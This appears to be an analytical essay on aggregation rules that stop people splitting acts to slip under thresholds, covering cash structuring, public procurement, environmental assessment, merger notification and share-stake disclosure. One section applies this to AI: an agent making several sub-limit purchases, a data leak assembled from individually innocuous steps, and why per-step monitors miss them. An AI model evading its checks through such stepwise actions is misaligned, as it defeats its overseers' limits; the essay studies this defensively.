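# Aggregation rules against stepwise evasion of limits, and whether AI specifications can use them

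## Why limits on single acts can be avoided in small steps

Many limits in law, business and engineering apply to one act at a time, so people can avoid them by splitting a large act into smaller ones. A company may let its staff spend up to a set amount without approval, for example, and a bank in the United States must report a cash deposit of more than 10,000 dollars. Someone who holds 27,000 dollars in cash can deposit 9,000 on Monday, 9,000 on Wednesday and 9,000 on Friday without triggering the report.

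A *threshold*, here 10,000 dollars, is a stated quantity above which a rule forbids an act or requires a report or review of it. *Splitting* means dividing one undertaking into parts that each stay under a threshold. *Stepwise evasion*, a broader term, means using steps that each stay within a limit to reach a result that the limit is meant to prevent. A cap of T on each act caps the total of n acts at n × T, so the total is unlimited if the number of acts is unlimited. Lowering the cap makes evasion more tedious but doesn't prevent it. With a threshold of 1,000 dollars, the same person needs 27 deposits, and every honest customer who deposits 1,500 dollars now triggers a report.

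### Four ways to split

In US law, *structuring* means splitting cash transactions to avoid a report, and its definition gives a fair idea of the methods people have tried. According to FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, the definition covers transactions of any amount, on one or more days, at one or more institutions, by a person acting alone or with others.

The basic method is to split by amount, for example by making three deposits of 9,000 dollars. The other ways of splitting keep anyone from adding the parts up again. A customer can split by date, spreading the deposits over a week or a year, or by person, sending two friends to the counter with 9,000 each. He can also split by kind of act, depositing 9,000, buying money orders with another 9,000 and buying official bank cheques with the rest. FFIEC lists such purchases among the schemes that bank staff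 should watch for, and adds that some buyers stay under 3,000 dollars to avoid a separate record-keeping rule that would make them show identification. Sometimes the splitting is finished before the money reaches the bank, which receives only a bundle of money orders with consecutive numbers and similar handwriting, perhaps from a dozen different shops.

A general name for this pattern is a *sum-threshold attack*. The effect the attacker wants depends on a sum, but the defender tests each part separately against a threshold. Suppose a messenger carries a list of 100 numbers, each blurred by independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and wants to raise their total by 100 without the recipient noticing. Adding 100 to one number would be obvious. Adding 1 to every number raises the total just as much, but changes each number by no more than noise often does. The noise in the total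 has a standard deviation of only 10, however, so a recipient who knows roughly what total to expect and checks it will find it ten standard deviations too high. The attack therefore works against recipients who don't check the total or don't know which numbers to add together.

### The parts of a counting rule

An *aggregation rule* settles which acts to add together before comparing them with a threshold. Its general form is this: add the sizes of all acts of kind K, done by actors in the set A, within the window W, and compare the total with the threshold T. In symbols, if act i has size xᵢ and happens at time tᵢ, the total at time t is

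S(t) = Σ xᵢ, over all acts i of kind K by an actor in A with t − W < tᵢ ≤ t,

and an actor breaches the limit when S(t) > T. W is the *lookback window*, the stretch of past time whose acts count. A picks out the *accountable actor*, the person or group to whom the rule charges all these acts as if one party had done them.

Somebody has to choose each of these four things, and an evader needs only one choice that leaves a gap. Suppose K is cash deposits, A a single customer, W one day and T 10,000 dollars. A customer who deposits 9,000 dollars on each of three days then never has a total above 9,000. If the bank widens W to a week, his total becomes 27,000, so he sends his friends instead. If it widens A to people who act together, he switches to money orders and cheques. If it widens K to every cash transaction, it catches him again, but he can still move 10,000 dollars a week, or 520,000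 a year, without exceeding T. Nobody widens K, A and W as far as possible, because each widening also groups unrelated transactions, such as a shop's ordinary takings or the separate savings of two brothers.

The formula also assumes that every act has a size and that someone measures it correctly. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a company preprint about AI systems that carry out business tasks in sequence, gives an insurance example in which the measurement fails. The insurer's policy sends any application with three or more serious exceptions to someone senior. An application arrives with four. One component resolves a mismatch between two addresses, the next removes an old loss as a duplicate, and another classes a discrepancy in floor area as immaterial. The component that decides on escalation then counts one exception and does not escalate.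 It applied the threshold correctly, but earlier components had already reduced the count, each by a judgement within its own remit.

### Accumulation that nobody planned

A series of acts under a threshold may also be innocent. The FFIEC warns examiners that a customer who deposits 9,900 dollars on a Monday and another 9,900 on the Wednesday has not necessarily structured the deposits, and that the bank should look at the account's history before drawing a conclusion. A small business with steady takings might deposit the same sums that an evader would choose.

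Routine work can push a total past a limit even when no one is trying to evade it. In another example from Kurady and colleagues, an insurer must refer an account to a manager if its losses over five years exceed $250,000. The first document shows losses of $210,000, and the account passes. A later document adds a claim of $75,000. No step repeats the check, so the insurer automatically quotes on an account with losses of $285,000.

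At the scale of a society, people whose acts combine to cause harm may have no common undertaking. In *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, the political theorist Kahn (2023) examines harms that arise when many people's acts combine without any intention to coordinate, and that are worse than the sum of the wrongful harm in the individual acts. She distinguishes three types. In the first, the acts add to a quantity that does its damage past a tipping point, and she treats greenhouse gases as an example. In the second, each contribution is too small to matter morally, but the total matters a great deal. She illustrates this with a later version of a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a thousand people each turn a dial that imperceptibly increases the current through a victim, who ends up in severe pain. In the third, which is the compound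 case, acts of different kinds produce the harm only in combination. For instance, zoning decisions, landlords' policies, government rules and common attitudes together make poor single mothers vulnerable to homelessness.

These cases lack the A of the formula. The contributors have no way of deciding together and no intention to act together, so no party can be held responsible for the whole. Kahn concludes that individuals have a duty to help create bodies able to govern the total and, where serious harm is close, to hold back in the meantime.

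An aggregation rule applies to totals, so it covers both planned and unplanned accumulation, whereas a ban on deliberate splitting covers only the planned kind and requires someone to prove the plan. If the damage comes from the total, intention matters for blame and punishment but hardly matters for prevention.

### Rules and standards

Legal theory has long distinguished precise rules from open-textured standards. Anyone with the facts can apply a *precise rule* by measuring and counting, such as checking whether a sum of cash exceeds 10,000 dollars. An *open-textured standard* uses terms such as "purpose" or "reasonableness", which judges or officials interpret case by case. US cash law contains both, since the reporting threshold is a number and the offence of structuring depends on the purpose of evading it.

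A precise rule lets honest people know exactly what is allowed, but it also lets evaders know where to stop. A standard gives them no such clear line. For example, the US definition of structuring extends to transactions conducted "in any manner", which covers methods its drafters never thought of. But someone has to interpret a standard, often after the event and with little evidence of what the person intended.

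The difference is even greater for a machine, because a program can compute S(t) and compare it with T, but no log contains a measure of whether an act was "for the purpose of evading" a limit. Kurady and colleagues raise this difficulty about their own proposed monitor. When a policy depends on a word such as "material", the monitor needs an interpreter. If that interpreter is a language model similar to the one being supervised, both may make the same mistake, in which case the monitor will not detect it.

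### The same weakness in AI specifications

The question matters in practice for *guaranteed-safe AI*, a family of approaches that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines by three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states formally which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Ideally this guarantee is a proof, but it can be weaker, such as an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The main public programme in this area, at the British research funder ARIA, initially aimed to build "gatekeepers" of this type for powerful AI. According to its director (Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*), by May 2026 it had turned towards tools for formal verification, with cybersecurity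 as the first application.

The framework allows specifications that cover more than single steps. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for temporal logics, which are formal languages for claims about whole sequences of events, and Ammann's example is a bound on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. An AI can avoid a limit in small steps when people write the specification as a test on each action, which is often the easiest kind to write.

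Kurady and colleagues give a small example of the problem. A company lets an AI purchasing agent spend up to 100 dollars per purchase without approval and up to 250 dollars a day. The agent makes three purchases of 90 dollars, each within the purchase limit, but the total of 270 dollars exceeds the daily limit. If the first and third purchases are identical, a check whose only input is the current purchase must give the same verdict on both. It either blocks the first, which the policy allows, or allows the third, which takes the agent over the daily limit. Making the check more accurate would not help, because its input doesn't include the earlier spending. Nor would a formal proof that the agent never makes a purchase above 100 dollars, since that proof would also hold for an agent that spends 2,700 dollars in a day. To enforce the daily limit only by capping single purchases, the company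 would have to know the maximum number of purchases per day. If that number were 25, the cap would have to be 10 dollars.

A monitor that checks each act alone lacks the *trace*, the recorded sequence of events in one run of the system, or a summary of it. A *stateful monitor* keeps such a record and uses it to judge new events. For purchases, the summary can be a running total, but different kinds of acts may have no common unit in which to add them. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an AI agent that reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it to an outsider. Each act can pass inspection alone, but together they leak data. The paper's monitor records the most sensitive data the agent has touched so far, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules turn this information into one of five risk levels.

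On 72 test runs in a simulated office, 38 of which contained a violation, this monitor caught 94.7% of the violations and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the safe runs. A language model that judged each step alone caught 52.6%, with false alarms on 38.2%. These figures are weaker evidence for the value of memory than they seem, because the monitor also receives the type of task, which is almost enough to predict violations in this data. Violations occurred in 180 of 200 runs of communication and data-handling tasks, but in only 6 of 157 runs of technical ones. Flagging every communication and data-handling run would catch 97% of all the violations and wrongly flag 12% of the safe runs, which is about as accurate as the monitor. The two identical purchases are better evidence against single-step checks.

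Safety guarantees can also weaken as steps add up. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, our confidence in a policy proven safe over n steps should be at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error probability of one in a thousand per step, that lower bound falls to about 37% after a thousand steps.

### Five answers

Lawmakers, courts, engineers and governments have responded to stepwise evasion in five main ways. The first is to count the parts together under a fixed rule, with K, A, W and T written down beforehand, as the law on public contracts and on mergers does. The second is to punish the splitting itself, as the US regulation on cash reports does by forbidding anyone to structure a transaction to evade a report (eCFR's *§ 1010.314 Structured transactions*). The third, used particularly by tax courts, is to judge a whole series of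 steps by its purpose or end result. The fourth, sometimes available to legislators, is to remove the threshold, so that even the smallest act counts and splitting gains nothing. The fifth is for disputes where no court has authority over the parties, such as territorial disputes between states. The defender can commit in advance to resist small steps, so that the opponent cannot count on each one being too minor to fight over.

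## Fixed counting rules in public contracts and building projects

Governments usually require officials to hold an open competition for a large contract but let them make small purchases under lighter rules. In the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Acquisition Thresholds for Small Business Contractors*, simplified procedures apply below one threshold, and below a lower one officials can pay with a government card. The lighter rules save money, because a competition for a box of printer paper would cost more to run than it could save. They also give an official who wants to favour a supplier or avoid paperwork a reason to split a large contract into smaller ones.

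Procurement law responds mainly with a fixed counting rule, and the rule's main advantage is that nobody has to prove a motive. Adding up a year's invoices is easy, whereas finding out why an official placed two orders instead of one may take interviews and a court case. A purchasing officer can work out which procedure applies before signing anything, and a supplier who never got the chance to bid can often recalculate the total from published contracts. The same total also creates the same duty for every buyer, whether they are corrupt or careless.

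A counting rule also leaves buyers free to divide a contract for good reasons. EU law encourages them to break large contracts into lots so that smaller firms can bid, and a ban on splitting would make that difficult.

### How EU law values a contract

The main EU statute is *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014). It applies to contracts at or above value thresholds that the European Commission revises every two years. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2152* (2025) set the thresholds that have applied since 1 January 2026: €5,404,000 for building works, €140,000 for most supplies and services bought by central government, and €216,000 for those bought by regional and local bodies. Contracts below these thresholds fall mainly under national rules.

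Under Article 5 of the directive, a contract's value is the buyer's estimate of the total amount payable, without VAT, including any options and renewals set out in the procurement documents. If a town hires cleaners for one year at €60,000 and reserves the right to renew three times, the contract counts as €240,000, which is over the threshold. A service contract with no stated total price and no fixed term counts as 48 times its monthly value, so €5,000 a month also comes to €240,000. For a framework agreement, which sets the terms for orders over several years, the buyer counts the maximum value of all the orders expected during its term. For regular purchases of the same type, the buyer adds up their value over 12 months or a financial year.

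In the previous section's formula, the accountable actor A is normally the whole public body, including all its departments. The kind of act K is less exact, because someone has to decide which supplies are "similar" and which contracts are of "the same type". The directive's preamble gives items of office furniture as an example of similar supplies, and suggests asking whether a typical supplier would stock them all.

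Suppose a town needs €500,000 worth of school furniture and divides the purchase into four lots, each below the €216,000 threshold. If the town could value each lot alone, it would not have to advertise across the EU. Under Article 5 it must add the lots together, and since the total exceeds the threshold, the directive applies to each lot.

| Lot | Estimated value | If each lot counted alone | Under Article 5 |
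|---|---|---|---|
| Desks | €190,000 | National rules | EU procedure |
| Chairs | €150,000 | National rules | EU procedure |
| Cupboards | €90,000 | National rules | EU procedure |
| Shelves | €70,000 | National rules | Town may exempt this lot |

The shelves qualify for an allowance for small lots. A buyer may exempt lots of supplies or services worth less than €80,000 each from EU procedures, as long as the exempted lots together make up no more than 20% of the whole, here €100,000. Splitting the purchase into smaller lots doesn't help much, because the allowance limits the exempted total as well as the size of each exempted lot. With 25 lots of €20,000, the town could exempt five and would still have to use EU procedures for the other €400,000.

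These rules may soon change. On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation that would replace the directive. The National Law Review's *EU Public Procurement Act* reports a political target to conclude negotiations by the end of 2027. According to Mondaq's *The Commission’s EU Public Procurement Act Proposal*, the new text would also regulate contract valuation.

### The US rule against breaking down requirements

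US federal law fixes less in advance. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *13.003 Policy* (2026) bars officials from splitting requirements that together exceed a threshold into smaller purchases "merely to" use simplified procedures or avoid the duties that apply above the micro-purchase threshold. A final rule in the Federal Register (2025) raised the micro-purchase threshold from $10,000 to $15,000 and the general threshold for simplified procedures from $250,000 to $350,000. For commercial products and services, simplified procedures extend to $9 million, or $15 million in special cases such as emergencies.

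The provision states the thresholds but does not specify how far back to count purchases or how to decide which needs belong together, and the word "merely" makes a violation depend on the buyer's purpose. Suppose an office manager buys $12,000 worth of chairs on Monday and another $12,000 worth on Thursday. Her receipts alone cannot show whether she broke the rule. She did if she wanted $24,000 worth all along and divided the order to stay under $15,000, but not if the second order was for staff whose arrival she learned of on Wednesday.

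The two systems also differ on standing arrangements. US officials can set up a blanket purchase agreement, a kind of charge account with a supplier for repeated needs. The FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul*, a rewrite of the federal purchasing rules, requires such an agreement for commercial goods to state a limit for each purchase, but makes a ceiling on the total optional. An EU buyer with a comparable framework agreement must count everything it might order.

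The rewrite keeps a narrower ban on dividing requirements. For noncommercial purchases, the FAR Council's *RFO Parts 13 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2026) forbids this only when the total exceeds the simplified acquisition threshold, now $350,000. The equivalent sentence for commercial products refers to thresholds "identified in this subpart", and the surrounding provisions don't mention the micro-purchase threshold. Read literally, the new wording may no longer cover the office manager's chairs, although other rules on government cards might.

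Some agencies already use the new text. The Department of Defense's *DoD RFO Deviation Part 12* told its contracting officers to apply the new commercial part instead of the codified version from 1 February 2026. Formal rulemaking started later. An alert from the law firm Wiley, *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), describes the first four of twelve planned proposals. In June, Government Executive (2026) listed the parts on commercial and simplified purchases among those not yet proposed.

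### Buyers whose needs really are separate

Adding purchases together can penalise buyers who aren't splitting contracts to evade a limit. A city might have 40 schools that each replace about €10,000 worth of broken furniture a year, or about €400,000 in total. If the city had to treat that as one contract, a head teacher who needed six chairs might wait months for an EU-wide competition.

Under the directive, a unit that is independently responsible for its own purchasing may value its purchases separately. More generally, a buyer must not subdivide a purchase "with the effect of" escaping the directive "unless justified by objective reasons". The preamble gives schools and kindergartens as examples of independent units and lists the signs of independence: the unit runs its own procurement procedures, makes its own buying decisions, has its own budget line, and signs and pays for its own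 contracts. Decentralised purchasing alone is not enough. An auditor can check all of this without establishing anyone's intent. A city could still give its schools separate budgets to avoid having their purchases counted together, but it would then actually lose control over those purchases, which makes this an unattractive way to evade the rule.

To decide whether building contracts form a single work, the EU's Court of Justice has looked at what the parts do. *Commission v France* (C-16/98, decided in 2000) concerned a large set of electricity and street-lighting contracts in the Vendée, a department in western France. The Court treated the extensions of the electricity network as one work, even though they lay in different municipalities, because the network functions as a whole. It treated the street-lighting schemes as separate works because each could operate without the others.

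This answers most of the objection, but it gives the fixed count a flexible exception. "Objective reasons" is open to interpretation, so a buyer in a borderline case can't be sure of the result in advance. The European rule still seems better designed than the US wording. A European buyer whose subdivision has the forbidden effect must justify it, whereas a US inspector must show that the official had no other reason for dividing the purchase, and officials can nearly always think of one.

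### Evidence from contracts just below the threshold

If buyers respond to a threshold, there should be too many contracts just below it. Economists call this excess *bunching*, and they measure it with a method that they also use for incomes near tax thresholds. They sort contracts into narrow bands of value, fit a smooth curve to the bands well away from the threshold, and use the curve to predict how many contracts the nearby bands would hold if the threshold had no effect. The excess is

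B = Σ (cⱼ − ĉⱼ), over the bands j just below the threshold,

where cⱼ is the actual number of contracts in a band and ĉⱼ the predicted number. If the curve predicts 100 contracts in the last band below the threshold and the band holds 160, the excess is 60, or 60% of the expected number. The estimate depends on the curve, and it can mislead where the threshold is a round number, because people like to write round numbers into budgets anyway. Data from before the threshold existed help to rule that out.

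Palguta and Pertold had such data for the Czech Republic. In *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (2017), they studied a reform that let officials choose which firms to invite, instead of holding an open competition, when a contract's anticipated value was below new thresholds, including one of 20 million koruna for building works. Contracts then bunched just under the thresholds. They also found that this manipulation was associated with a threefold increase in contracts going to firms that could hide their owners. This is stronger evidence of favouritism than the bunching is, because buyers who only wanted to save time would have no particular reason to prefer such firms.

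*Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2024) finds a similar pattern in Hungary after a reform gave officials more discretion over contracts with an anticipated value below a threshold. The number of contracts changes sharply at that threshold, and Szucs estimates that discretion led to higher prices and less productive contractors.

Neither result shows that buyers were splitting contracts, because there are other ways to end up below a threshold. A buyer who planned to spend €230,000 might drop a few items and spend €210,000, a real reduction that no counting rule should prohibit. Another buyer might write down €210,000 while expecting to pay €230,000. Both cases remove one contract from above the threshold and add one below it, whereas splitting a €400,000 contract in half removes one from well above the threshold and adds two of €200,000 below it. To tell the explanations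 apart, a researcher would need to compare final prices with estimates and look for clusters of similar contracts from the same buyer.

Understated estimates are the hardest possibility for a fixed rule to deal with. Article 5 relies on a value "as estimated by the contracting authority" when the procedure begins, so the person with a reason to evade the rule also supplies the number it uses. If every lot is estimated 10% too low, adding the lots together correctly still gives a total that is 10% too low. These two studies can't show how much splitting the rule prevents, because they compare different levels of discretion rather than buyers with and without a counting rule.

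### Project splitting in environmental assessment

Builders can split projects much as officials split purchases. Under a European directive of 1985, developers must study the environmental effects of certain projects before they get permission. When one developer divides one project, the fairly simple remedy is to assess the project as a whole. In *Commission v Spain* (C-227/01, decided in 2004), Spain argued that 13 kilometres of new track between Valencia and Tarragona was too short to count as a long-distance railway. The Court of Justice looked at the whole line of about 250 kilometres. It noted that governments could otherwise escape the directive by building long railways in short sections.

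*Commission v Ireland* (C-392/96, decided in 1999) was harder because the parts could belong to different people. Ireland required an assessment for new forests above 70 hectares and for peat extraction above 50 hectares. Its forestry rule included an aggregation rule, which added any adjacent land that the same applicant had planted within the previous three years. But several developers could each plant just under 70 hectares next to one another, and nobody would have to assess the resulting forest. Ireland did not dispute that peat extraction projects had never undergone an assessment, although the industry had mechanised and bogs of conservation value were disappearing.

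The Court accepted that governments may set thresholds, but held that Ireland had exceeded its discretion by considering only the size of projects and ignoring their nature, location and cumulative effects. Part of this problem concerns the accountable actor, and a government could address it by counting all the planting in an area, whoever does it. Location is harder to account for because ten hectares of rare bog and ten hectares of ordinary pasture are not interchangeable, as euros of public spending largely are, so even a correct total in hectares can be a poor measure of the damage. The current EU directive on environmental assessment, from 2011, still permits thresholds, but authorities deciding case by case whether a project needs an assessment must consider its effects in combination with those of other existing and approved projects.

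Counting by area also weakens the claim that a fixed rule treats everyone equally. If three landowners have each planted 60 hectares in a valley without an assessment, a fourth who wants to plant 20 may have to pay for a study of the damage all four might do together. This problem doesn't arise when a town exceeds a procurement threshold, because the town made all the earlier purchases itself.

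## Fixed counting rules for mergers and share stakes

Competition authorities usually review a takeover in advance only if it exceeds a certain size. Reviewing takeovers afterwards works badly, because by then the two firms have combined their staff, premises and customers. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, describes a US gas company that bought its only potential rival. The government's challenge lasted 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times. Since 1976 the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act has required US firms to notify the government of large mergers before completing them.

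A firm can avoid merger review by buying many small competitors. Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* gives the example of kidney dialysis, for which patients travel to a nearby clinic several times a week. A local market might consist of two clinics worth $3–5 million each. If one buys the other, competition there ends, but the US currently exempts any merger worth less than $134 million, so a chain can do this in town after town without review.

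An investor can also take over a single company by buying its shares in small lots. The other shareholders sell at the ordinary market price because they don't know that anyone is building a large stake.

### Three rules for adding up takeovers

The European Union's Merger Regulation of 2004 applies mainly when the firms' combined worldwide turnover exceeds €5 billion and at least two of them each have more than €250 million of turnover in the EU. If a buyer takes only part of a company, only the turnover of that part counts on the seller's side. A seller could therefore avoid review by selling one division at a time. Article 5(2) prevents this by treating two or more such sales between the same parties within two years as a single deal, dated to the last sale.

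According to a 2008 European Commission notice, this provision is meant to stop parties from splitting up a sale to avoid review. But it applies whatever they intended, and even if the businesses are in different sectors. It doesn't cover purchases from different sellers. The Commission can combine those only if they depend on each other, for example if a buyer agrees to take two companies on condition that both sales go through. A buyer who wants to avoid review can leave out the condition and sign the contracts some months apart.

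The US rule, 16 CFR 801.13, is designed for share purchases. As the FTC (Federal Trade Commission) applies it, a buyer adds the value of the voting shares it already holds in a company to the value of those it is about to buy. A buyer who holds $100 million worth and wants another $40 million worth is therefore over the threshold. Earlier purchases count however old they are, as long as the buyer still holds the shares. For assets such as factories or clinics, generally only purchases from the same seller within the previous 180 days count. According to an FTC overview, a buyer who has acquired assets from a company and now wants shares in it does not add the two together, nor does a buyer add companies it already controls to the next company it buys from the same seller.

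Australia made notification compulsory on 1 January 2026, and its rule is the only one of the three aimed at firms that buy one competitor after another. The Australian Government's *Competition and Consumer (Notification of Acquisitions) Determination 2025* (2025) normally requires parties to notify a deal if their combined Australian revenue is at least A$200 million and the target's is at least A$50 million. The buyer must add to the target's revenue that of other businesses it has acquired in the past three years if they mainly supply the same or substitutable goods or services, regardless of who sold them or where in Australia they operate. The A$50 million threshold falls to A$10 million if the buyer's Australian revenue is at least A$500 million.

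### One series under all three rules

Suppose an international dental group buys five companies that run clinics. The first two belong to the same seller, P, and the others to Q, R and S. To compare the counting rules rather than the thresholds, assume each company is about 60% of the size that would trigger notification by itself: €150 million of turnover in the EU, a price of $80 million in the US, or A$30 million of revenue in Australia. The buyer has more than €5 billion of turnover worldwide, well over €250 million of it in the EU, and A$300 million of revenue in Australia. In the EU example, each company operates in only one country, so a lower threshold for firms active in several countries doesn't apply.

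| Purchase | Seller | EU | US | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | P | No | No | No |
| October 2026 | P | Yes, total €300m | No | Yes, total A$60m |
| May 2027 | Q | No | No | Yes, total A$90m |
| January 2028 | R | No | No | Yes, total A$120m |
| September 2028 | S | No | No | Yes, total A$150m |

The EU rule catches the second purchase, and the Commission would examine the first along with it. The US rule catches none of the five. The Australian rule catches every purchase after the first, because deals notified only under the serial rule stay in the count.

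The US rule does better if the buyer instead acquires five lots of shares in one company, each worth $80 million. The buyer must then notify the second lot, which would bring its holding to $160 million. The EU regulation covers only purchases that bring control. When a series of share purchases brings control within "a reasonably short period", the European Commission treats the whole series as one deal, even if there are several sellers.

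The Australian rule can miss a series of very small acquisitions. According to the ACCC's *About thresholds and exemptions*, a guide from the country's competition authority, earlier acquisitions with revenue below A$2 million don't count, and the determination also exempts a new purchase of that size from the serial rule. A chain could therefore buy 27 practices with revenue of A$1.9 million each, or A$51.3 million in all, without notifying any of them. An anti-avoidance provision that the Australian Treasury (2025) described in its notes on a draft of the determination may prevent this. The final text defines a "scheme" broadly enough to include a course of conduct by one party alone. Such a provision seems necessary because the A$2 million exclusion applies to each acquisition separately.

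### What happened when the US raised its threshold

In 2001 the US raised its main merger notification threshold from $15 million to $50 million. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) used this change to estimate the effect of notification, comparing newly exempt deals with deals above $50 million, which firms still had to notify. A recession or a stock-market fall should affect both groups, so a change in only the first is probably due to the new threshold. The paper also separated horizontal mergers, those between firms in the same industry, from other mergers because horizontal mergers are more likely to reduce competition.

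The sample contained more than 57,000 mergers over 18 years. Among newly exempt deals, investigations fell almost to zero and horizontal mergers rose sharply, by about 324 a year according to Wollmann's online appendix (2018). Other mergers accounted for almost none of the increase. If the exemption had only saved firms paperwork, both kinds of merger should have become more common. The pattern suggests that notification had been deterring firms from buying their competitors.

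Stapp accepts the design but objects that it can't show whether the extra mergers did any harm. Wollmann's industry categories are much broader than the markets in which firms compete. In 52 of 80 criminal cartel cases Stapp cites, the official industry was at least 100 times as large as the market the cartel seemed to cover. Blocked mergers were also too rare to reveal a change in enforcement, at about 13 a year before the reform and 9 a year after it.

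Wollmann's later study of dialysis addresses much of this because it uses data on local markets and patients' health. About 4,000 clinics changed owners between 1996 and 2017, and roughly half of these changes were exempt from notification. When firms had to give notice of a purchase that would have made a local market highly concentrated, the FTC made them sell clinics in up to about 90% of cases. The rate for exempt purchases was close to zero, even when they created a monopoly. After exempt purchases that greatly increased concentration, patient survival fell by 2 percentage points from 86%, and the hospitalisation rate rose by 4 points from 64%.

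None of this proves that the buyers were splitting deals, because a clinic worth $4 million is below the threshold simply by being small. There is separate evidence that some buyers respond to the threshold. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, a study in the *Journal of Finance*, finds 28% to 45% more deals than expected just below it. As with the Czech contracts, that could reflect adjusted prices rather than divided deals. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* is more relevant to serial buying. It compares industries that were more and less exposed to the 2001 reform over two decades, and associates the reform with a shift towards deals within an industry and by repeat buyers.

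### Challenging a series afterwards

An authority can challenge a series of takeovers under general competition law even without a rule that counts a buyer's earlier ones. In 2023 the FTC sued U.S. Anesthesia Partners and Welsh Carson, the private equity firm that had founded it, alleging that they had bought more than a dozen anaesthesia practices in Texas and then raised prices. In May 2024 a federal judge dismissed the claims against Welsh Carson but let the case against U.S. Anesthesia Partners continue. Welsh Carson settled with the FTC in January 2025, agreeing to limit its role in the company and to give notice of some future deals. The claims against U.S. Anesthesia Partners were still pending then, more than twelve years after the company was founded.

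EU law has a similar fallback. In the 2023 *Towercast* judgment, the Court of Justice held that a national authority may examine a completed takeover below all the merger thresholds as a possible abuse of a dominant position. This rule applies only if the buyer was already dominant, so it can't stop the purchases by which a firm becomes dominant.

US agencies have tried to get more information before deals close. A court in Texas struck down an expanded notification form, and the FTC appealed. In March 2026 the FTC and the Department of Justice asked for public comments on the form. Wollmann reports that Washington State introduced its own reporting requirements for all industries, and that California and Colorado followed.

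### The burden on harmless deals

Counting more purchases also means reviewing more that harm nobody. Australia's three-year count ignores geography, so a dental group that buys practices in Sydney and Perth must count them together, although no patient would choose between them. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin counted 158 notifications and waiver applications in the first quarter of 2026, more than half the number of mergers the authority had assessed in the previous three years. Fees range from A$8,300 to A$1.595 million, according to Mondaq. Failing to notify a deal when required can be much more serious than paying the fee, because the deal is then automatically void. Arnold Bloch Leibler, another law firm, says this applies even if the deal doesn't harm competition, although a court can uphold it.

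A cheaper procedure for harmless deals partly answers this objection. Australian firms can apply for a waiver, which Thomsons describes as a simple, low-cost route for deals that clearly pose no material risk. Authorities could also use a much shorter form for small deals.

The dialysis study suggests that a broad duty to notify can be worth its cost. Wollmann estimates that requiring notification of every dialysis merger from 1996 to 2017 would have produced benefits of about $2.1 billion, mainly from longer lives, for $10 million in extra public spending. He leaves out the firms' costs, but these would have to be very large to reverse the result. If each of the roughly 2,000 exempt changes of ownership had cost the parties $100,000 in legal fees, the total would have been $200 million, less than a tenth of the benefit.

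This is one industry, with very local markets and patients who can die from poor care. The same calculation for garden centres might give the opposite result. The case for counting is strongest where markets are small and the buyer keeps buying the same kind of business. A local version of the Australian rule, which added only purchases within the same area, would exempt more of the harmless deals, but parties would have to argue about where each market ends before they knew whether to notify.

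### The 5% line for share stakes

Share ownership laws protect other shareholders by requiring disclosure. In the United States, anyone who comes to own more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must publicly report the stake and explain their plans for the company. Those who qualify as passive investors can file a shorter form that leaves out the plans. Many European countries set a similar threshold at 5% or lower.

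The threshold applies to the total holding, so splitting a purchase into smaller ones doesn't avoid it. An investor who buys 0.1% a month crosses a 5% threshold in the fifty-first month. This rule is simpler than a lookback window because the shares someone still owns are already a record of past purchases. It doesn't work for cash deposits or emissions, which leave the actor with no holding to count.

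Investors can still split a stake between several people. To prevent this, US law has a "group" test, which counts people who act together to acquire, hold or sell a company's shares as one owner. Three funds with 3% each must report a stake of 9% if they are acting together, but not if they chose the company independently. Proving that they acted together is often difficult. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces these rules, addressed a common tactic in which a large investor tells another fund that it is about to disclose a stake, intending the fund to buy first. If the fund does so, the two may have formed a group.

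The SEC also shortened the deadline for reporting that a stake has crossed 5%. Investors used to have ten calendar days, but since February 2024 they have had five business days. Suppose an investor crosses 5% on a Monday and buys another 0.5% on each later trading day. Under the old deadline, which fell on the Thursday of the following week, the stake could reach 9% before the investor had to disclose it. Under the new one, it could reach about 7.5%.

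### LVMH and Hermès

In October 2010 the French luxury group LVMH announced that it held 14.2% of Hermès, the family-controlled maker of handbags and silk scarves, and would soon hold 17.1%. The stake had cost about €1.45 billion. French law required investors to disclose a holding above 5%, but LVMH had never reported one in Hermès.

LVMH's subsidiaries had kept their direct holding just below 5%. For the rest, LVMH used cash-settled equity swaps, which are contracts with a bank that pay out according to a share's price. In a swap on a million shares at €80 each, the bank pays the client €20 million if the price rises to €100, and the client pays the bank €20 million if it falls to €60. To avoid betting on the price, the bank typically buys a million shares, whose gains and losses cancel those on the contract. The client has the financial risk of owning the shares without owning any. When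 the contract ends, the bank has a large block of shares it no longer needs, and the client is the obvious buyer.

LVMH had spread its swaps among several banks, so no single bank's block had to cross 5% either. In October 2010 it arranged to settle the contracts in shares instead of cash, and within days its visible stake rose from under 5% to 14.2%. The disclosure rule at the time counted shares and rights to obtain shares but not contracts that paid only cash, so the swaps had fallen into a gap in K, the general formula's term for the kind of act that counts.

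In 2013 the enforcement committee of the French market regulator, the AMF, fined LVMH €8 million for not properly disclosing the swaps in its 2008 and 2009 accounts and for not telling the public that it was preparing to acquire a stake. The committee did not punish LVMH for failing to report a stake above 5%. LVMH maintained that the swaps had begun as a financial investment and that it had decided to take the shares only in October 2010. The fine was close to the legal maximum of €10 million but just over 0.5% of what the stake had cost, so it would hardly deter another buyer.

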